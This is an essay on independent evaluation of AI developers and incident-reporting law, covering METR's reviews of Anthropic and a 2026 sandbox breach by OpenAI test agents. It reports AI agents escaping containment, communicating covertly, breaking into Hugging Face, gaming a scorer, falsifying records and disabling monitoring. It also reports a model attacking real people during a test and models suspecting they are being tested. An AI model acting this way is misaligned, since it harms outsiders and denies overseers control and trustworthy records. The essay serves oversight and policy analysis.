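A company's veto over publication matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether a favorable review is typical or the only one the company allowed. METR's review was critical, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to block criticism.

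METR took no payment for a larger assessment it carried out at Anthropic that autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze data. METR still depends on Anthropic to invite it back for another assessment.

### Anthropic's argument

The report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally and called "Model 2". The concern is that a model with wide access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen, including a model doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of its successors or copying itself to outside computers.

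Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and estimates the risk from each roughly as a product:

chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

The first kind is misalignment that Anthropic has already seen. The company argues that it would do little harm and that safeguards would probably catch the worst of it. The second is severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior almost everywhere. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely" to exist, partly because it hasn't seen any in earlier models with similar training. It is less sure of its safeguards here, which it considers "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

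The third kind is also unknown but appears only in particular circumstances, which makes it harder to find. Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low because a model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe and today's models aren't capable enough to do so.

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If a model can't do this, the lack of any sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but it is much weaker evidence if the model can.

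### Agreement for a different reason

A developer can give three kinds of reason for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe: the model isn't inclined to, the company can stop it, or the model isn't capable of it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly for the third reason. They relied much less on the company's safeguards or on its alignment training, which is meant to give models the right inclinations.

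Progress in AI directly undermines only the capability argument of the three. Suppose an act of sabotage takes 20 steps and one mistake exposes it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of finishing (0.9^20). At 99% reliability, the chance is 82%. The model may look only slightly better on an ordinary test, but its developer can no longer argue that it would fail at sabotage.

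Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the figure very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. At any of those rates, a judgment based on what July's models can do needs to be renewed often.

It is also hard to show that a model's abilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit, so it relied on judgment rather than measurement. It reasonably concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because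 the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for this conclusion.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

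In both cases Anthropic was probably right about the risk but hadn't shown it. The safety-case rule that Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors proposed would have required the company to supply a better argument. A strict regulator would not have accepted "probably low, because the model isn't good enough yet" for long.

### What a public reader would have concluded

Anthropic's 186-page public report describes the company's monitoring in some detail. Automated systems review records of the models' actions, mostly afterwards. Other measures are meant to prevent harm directly, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and checks on code changes. Anthropic also lists important limitations of this monitoring. A careful reader could conclude that the risk was low, that the monitoring was imperfect but decent, and that the company was being candid. In *Anthropic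 Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the public version moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic hadn't left out the worst.

Jurkovic and colleagues had seen some of what Anthropic left out, and it moved them in the other direction. This matters more the more heavily a reader was relying on the monitoring. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and then learns that Anthropic has found none. If the monitoring would catch such misalignment 90% of the time, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If it would catch it only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95), which is nearly five times as high.

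Withholding evidence doesn't always mislead readers. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that the company planned to redact, and judged that the public would lose little understanding without them. The October case was different because the missing examples made the company look worse. METR disclosed this, so readers who can't see the examples still know to view the company less favorably than the published evidence suggests.

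Anthropic gave its general reasons for secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review. It says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computation and training. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The security argument is plausible for examples of failed monitoring, since a detailed account of what the monitors missed would help someone trying to evade them. It is weaker for summary figures, because Anthropic could probably publish how many failures it found, and how long each went unnoticed, without revealing much.

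### What each level of access can reveal

Casper, Kolt and their colleagues described the main levels of access in a 2024 paper on audits. These include question-and-answer ("black-box") access, white-box access, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company trained, tested and released the model.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
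|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Set tasks and count successes | Abilities and faults the model shows readily | Rare failures; abilities the model holds back |
| White-box | Examine the model's internal signals as it works | Inputs that cause failures; signs that it suspects a test | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Abilities hidden by refusals or deliberate underperformance | How the company uses and monitors the model |
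| Internal documents and staff | Read test records and question the people who ran the tests | Dropped tests, ignored warnings, gaps in monitoring | Whatever nobody at the company has noticed |

Suppose a model fails all fifty of its attempts to break into a practice network. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions can try different wording or better tools, but may never learn whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it. With white-box access, the evaluator can calculate which changes to a question would make a harmful answer more likely. Fine-tuning is a more direct test. If the model starts to succeed after a little training on similar exercises, it probably had most of the ability already.

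None of these would show that the company had run twelve tests and described only nine. To find that out, the evaluator needs company records or interviews with staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed staff. But an evaluator with documents and no access to the model has to accept the company's results, so the levels of access work best in combination.

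METR's June test of Mythos 5 was mostly of the first type, with a little background information from Anthropic. The October review is harder to classify because the reviewers had internal information that questioning the model would not have produced, but it came from a single document written by the company under review. They could find gaps in the document's argument and weigh its examples, but they could not check whether the examples were typical or look for others.

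Access is only part of what makes an examination trustworthy. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and their colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from time-limited examinations of a system to continuous checks on a company, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The October review belongs at the bottom of this scale or just below it, because the reviewers ran no tests of their own and depended on Anthropic to describe the facts honestly. This isn't an accusation against Anthropic, but readers can learn a lot from such a review only if they already trust the company.

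### Evaluators inside the company

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms in future, and METR already had such terms for another project. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic provided them with equipment and office space. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis but could require some redactions.

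The first results came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR also used this access to review a second part of the August report, where Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but calls it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than the shared conclusion suggests, because a company sets such a threshold so that it acts before the danger is serious.

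METR's greater access came with more secrecy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and identify the findings that depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

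The October reviewers saw one document and could publish everything they wrote. The November team saw far more, but readers can't check much of its reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might well have interpreted it differently.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists have to trust them only not to lie and can judge the rest for themselves. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods. The public could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is difficult if both publish only a verdict. Cotra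 concedes that companies' trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

How much secrecy is tolerable depends on what the evaluator is assessing. If an evaluator reports that a company monitors 95% of its internal use, as promised, readers need to trust only that the evaluator counted correctly. If the evaluator reports that the risk of misalignment is low, readers are relying on dozens of scientific judgments, so they have much more reason to want the evidence. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

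### Voluntary reviews and required audits

METR's reviews and the audits Illinois will require have nearly opposite strengths. METR asked whether the risk was low, which is what the public most wants to know, while an Illinois auditor will check only compliance. None of METR's main criticisms in October would necessarily count as a violation.

The law, however, will guarantee the Illinois auditor access to information and publication, both of which METR had to negotiate. Anthropic gave METR better terms in the autumn but could withdraw them. The company says it signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't determine what they may see.

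A voluntary system also tends to miss the companies with the most to hide, because they can choose not to invite a reviewer. Anthropic had the highest overall score in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so METR's criticisms of its report probably don't mean it is unusually careless. An equally thorough review of a company near the bottom of the index could reveal much worse problems.

An Illinois auditor could still have compared the redacted and unredacted reports to check whether withholding the examples made the public version misleading. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but someone with a duty to the public would at least have made that comparison.

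Cotra doubts that either kind of examination can verify much yet. She considers companies' claims about loss of control too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove, and calls for investigations that produce new evidence. She is right about the central claim in Anthropic's report, since no accepted test can establish that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Her objection is less persuasive for simpler facts that can be checked now, such as whether monitoring was switched on.

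### When the developer doesn't know either

An evaluator with access to every company document still can't find a problem there if nobody at the company has noticed it. On 30 July, for example, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

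The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in among them, from January. Anthropic did not know about this break-in on 15 July, the date for which it assessed the risk, so neither a public reader nor an auditor with the company's complete list of known incidents would have learned of it.

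The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although the search relied on a model from the same family to recognize the misbehavior. Preparing evidence for the outside review also made Anthropic look at its own records again, which is a benefit of such reviews whatever the reviewer concludes.

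A harder problem arises when the test changes the model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, it reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results may reveal little about how it would behave in actual use.

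Suppose testers run 1,000 such situations, and the model mentions no suspicion in 40 of them. Suppose also that it misbehaves 5% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. The testers would expect to see two failures, a rate of 0.2%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there would be close to 5%, or 25 times the rate in testing. Looking only at the 40 unsuspicious cases would help, but the model would have a 13% chance of passing them all (0.95^40). Those cases may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

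The 96% figure doesn't show that this is happening. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same either way. The figure would also matter less if the model were just as suspicious in real use, because the tests would then be a fair sample. But a developer can no longer present good behavior in these tests as a direct forecast of good behavior elsewhere, and has to show separately that suspicion makes no difference.

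The finding concerns a newer model than the ones in Anthropic's August report, so it doesn't refute that report. Anthropic had also listed as a limitation of its argument that models might recognize tests more often than it believes. But the trend is unfavorable. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's own tests indicated that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

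Suspicion can also make bad results look harmless. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

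Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing such an attack on the grounds that the model "thought it wasn't real", and treat the behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. That seems right, because a model that wrongly treats its victims as simulated will do the same damage as one that disregards harm to real people.

Greater access can reduce the uncertainty. With white-box access, evaluators can look for internal signs that the model suspects a test, even when its written reasoning never mentions it, or try to suppress those signs and see whether its behavior changes. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, which only the company has. But nobody yet knows how to confirm that a capable model has stopped suspecting a test, so an auditor who received all of the company's test results would share its uncertainty about what they mean.

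## The Hugging Face breach and the rules on incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. California's incident reporting rules had been in force since January, but state officials said the break-in didn't meet the threshold for a report.

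### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking in order to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training discovered in May that they could use that service to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed both uses at about that time. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

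The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. A day later, OpenAI's investigators found that someone had taken it over, so they shut it down, blocked the routes they knew about and informed the company that makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave notes and get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test, and on 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the systems that run its service. They gained administrator-level control of some of these systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It later said that the agents had also accessed five customer data sets, according to Xinhua's *California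 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

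On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents taking over parts of the company's research systems. While investigating this on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the break-in a week after the attack ended and 23 days after the alarm of 27 June.

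OpenAI first told the public on 21 July, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). California's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The technical report partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's own alarm started the investigation, but its staff needed Hugging Face's records to confirm where the agents had been.

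The announcement also left out the events of May, June and early July. OpenAI described the agents' message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, as Fortune (2026) reported, and published the 37-page technical report on 26 August. In the report, it conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. The company deserves credit for doing so, but the lack of a requirement also meant that OpenAI decided how much the public would learn about the missed warnings, and when.

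### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They published their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

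They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although the version in the test had weaker safeguards.

METR also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they were trying to get the test's solutions. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

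In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also tampered with the evidence by leaving false records of what they had done. The examples that METR found were small experiments, and where the agents explained why, their stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than human staff.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine the events of May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response. They also didn't study how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, the two questions that matter most for predicting the next incident.

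The investigators also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July.

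OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, and its candor is a reason to trust them, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about future invitations.

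### Similar cases elsewhere

Reports of incidents involving other developers soon followed. Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins it had found in its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test. Meta disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

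In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the silence of Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had no such incidents. By the end of September, two of the companies it named were known to have had them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the summer's cases from the developers, a hacked company, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of the cases came to light through a mandatory reporting system.

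### Whether anyone had to report it

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and it defines four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer suffers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
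- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage). The remaining criterion is deception. The agents hid from OpenAI's systems and falsified records, but the law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

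Officials said that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That was a reasonable conclusion on the wording of the statute, though the question was closer than it looks. A strict official could have argued that the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Much of the problem goes back to September 2025, when legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

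New York's final act follows California's categories, including the words "death or bodily injury", so the breach would probably not be reportable there either once the act takes effect. The broader version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well. Illinois based its act on the other two states' laws, and the result there would probably be the same.

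The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more widely, as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a company to send its first report on a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its model to the breach on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July.

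| | Did the breach require a report? | To whom | By when | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, only anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York | Probably not, even once the law is in force | DIGIT, the state's AI office | 72 hours; the duty starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
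| Illinois | Probably not, even once the law is in force | Emergency management agency | The duty starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| European Union | Yes, for a company following the Code | AI Office | Without undue delay; five days under the Code | No |

California and Europe reached different results because California generally requires a report only after an injury or a catastrophe, while the Code makes a serious cyberattack reportable in itself. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. It may not have been required to, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that a company is only testing. But a company that has signed the Code and faces large fines has good reason to notify the authorities before that question is settled.

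Even a qualifying incident in California would have stayed confidential, because the statute, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts reports from public records requests. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but don't have to. A report must include the date, a "short and plain" description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to explain the cause.

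A later discovery comes closer to California's definition. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. The remaining questions would be whether the agents used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI told the state.

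### Near misses and models in testing

GovAI made seven recommendations on incident reporting in September. The first two are to include near misses and to cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. These two would do the most good, because the breach had several precursors, all of which happened inside OpenAI and injured nobody.

Responders traced the agents' activity to the test after the alarm of 27 June. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to near misses, a report would have been due by about 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due around 30 June, eight days before the agents got back online. A report on the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July under California's deadline and 8 July under New York's. Reports filed at the 15-day deadline would therefore have come too late to help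 Hugging Face.

A report in June might not have prevented the attack either. The official who read it could have misjudged the incident just as OpenAI's on-call staff did. But somebody at the company would have had to write it, and probably show it to someone more senior. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand how significant the message board was. A written report would have given them another chance to understand this.

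A good trigger for a report would be an agent getting past a control meant to contain it, or using access that nobody gave it, whether or not this causes harm. That would include the internet access of 26 May and the takeover of 26 June. A rule covering every attempt to reach something forbidden would also include the failed attempt of 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get online, but it would bring in a vast number of trivial attempts too. Developers could report failed attempts as monthly totals instead.

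### What aviation shows

A 1974 crash taught commercial aviation the value of sharing information about near misses. On 1 December, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

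The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the pilot, with a date stamp that proves when the report arrived.

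The immunity is limited, since the FAA can still investigate a violation it learns about in another way and record a finding against the pilot. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and it didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report itself in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes.

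NASA has received more than two million reports under this system, including about 100,000 a year recently. The reports are good for discovering hazards, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews have misread. They can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify most of the accounts. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it more often or may have become more willing to admit it. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake when they think a controller noticed it.

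The same caution will apply to AI, because a developer with 80 reported incidents may be more dangerous than one with five, or it may have better monitoring. A regulator that ranked companies by their number of reports would reward those that monitored their systems less carefully.

Some features of aviation reporting won't transfer easily. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only about a dozen companies are large frontier developers, and very few of them could be the source of a report about hundreds of agents taking a hacking test. Pilots also report for themselves, whereas SB 53 puts the duty on the company. On 27 June, the responders on call knew the most about the agents' behavior, so it would make sense to let individual employees report near misses too, with protection from both their employer and the state.

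### Safe harbor and legal exposure

GovAI recommends trying out a safe harbor, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Without one, companies have a reason to hold back, because an honest report can become evidence against them. OpenAI told California investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and the figure soon appeared in the state's lawsuit.

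The same lawsuit also shows the risk of disclosing too little. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, and the state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. A company that doesn't disclose incidents may face a worse case later, when a subpoena reveals the full number.

A good safe harbor would protect reporting without excusing the harm. As the aviation rules suggest, regulators could waive or reduce penalties for a near miss that a company reports on time and in full, but not for deliberate violations or incidents that injure an outsider. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported June's takeover without fear of a fine, and Hugging Face could still have sued over July's break-in, using its own records as evidence.

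American law already makes a similar distinction for air crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause, but nobody may use its report as evidence in a suit for damages, so victims have to prove their case from the underlying facts. This lets investigators write frankly, and the airline can still be held liable.

A company might report a vague version of an incident just to qualify for protection. To prevent this, the protection should cover only the facts in the report, and lapse if the company leaves out something important that it knew. GovAI is right to propose a pilot, because nobody knows how much the fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Embarrassment and the loss of trade secrets may matter just as much, and a safe harbor does little about either.

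### Investigating the worst cases

GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's work for OpenAI strongly supports this, both because of what METR found and because of what OpenAI excluded. According to The Decoder, METR had itself called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least checking the work.

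An investigator with legal powers could have followed the evidence back to May and asked why nobody stopped the test on 27 June. Such an investigator would also have decided independently what to publish, subject to rules on security and trade secrets. But few people are qualified to do this work, and they are already busy testing models. Three of them needed six days and a great deal of computing power to study less than a week of activity. A state should therefore reserve full investigations for cases such as a model entering an outsider's systems, and let companies investigate less serious incidents themselves.

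Two further recommendations, on agent attribution and record-keeping, would make investigations easier. Attribution means being able to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Hugging Face didn't know for a week whose agents had attacked it. If a reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, it can't start until the developer learns that its agents are responsible. Developers could, for example, register their tests' network addresses with a body that hacked companies can contact. Attribution would never be perfect, because an agent trying to hide could route its traffic through other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents sometimes did.

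GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. In OpenAI's case, restarts of the test environment had erased small parts of many transcripts, and agents had falsified others. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to keep everything related to the intrusion. The letter came two weeks after the disclosure and nearly a month after the attack began, and an automatic duty to preserve evidence would take effect sooner. The duty should cover the model as well as its records and give investigators a secure way to test the model, because METR could study what the agents had written but not how the research model would behave in a slightly different situation.

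Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix what went wrong, that someone check that they carry out those plans, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The TWA crash and the similar break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are good arguments for sharing lessons. The EU's system received OpenAI's notice, but GovAI points out that the system doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely with one another.

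### Too many reports, or too much detail

Opponents can object that near-miss rules would give officials more trivial reports than they could handle. If a dozen developers each had 100 reportable incidents a year, the state would receive 1,200 reports, or about 23 a week. NASA handles nearly 2,000 aviation safety reports a week. New York's AI office, which had one full-time employee in September, would struggle with 23, but a team of ten could read them all and look closely at the worst. The objection is much stronger if the definition includes failed attempts, since a single test can involve tens of thousands of agents.

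Reports could also help attackers, which justifies handling them carefully and delaying publication, but not withholding them from the authorities. OpenAI's agents found flaws in widely used software that its maker hadn't known about, and attackers would want access to a government database of such flaws. But officials don't need the technical details to know that agents escaped from a test. A first report could state what happened, which outsiders it affected and whether it was over, while the details went only to the software's maker until it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI did something similar when it informed the maker on 6 July.

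### OpenAI's proposal and California's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and it proposed a narrower definition. According to The Next Web, developers would have to watch for behavior that might let a model bypass an outside organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information.

This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the takeover of the software service in June or the agents' intrusion into research systems in July, because both belonged to OpenAI. It might also not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without accessing confidential information. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls, but a duty to secure a system doesn't require the developer to tell the state when that security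 fails. GovAI's approach is better because the warning signs appeared on OpenAI's systems weeks before an outsider was harmed.

In the meantime, California turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

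The complaint's title page names two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Governments have long used public nuisance against polluters and others who interfere with rights the whole community shares. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the state can prove that a business practice was "unlawful" by showing that it violated another statute. Some of Bonta's accusations resemble conduct that SB 53 bans, such as making misleading statements and ignoring a published framework. Neither ban depends on whether the breach was reportable.

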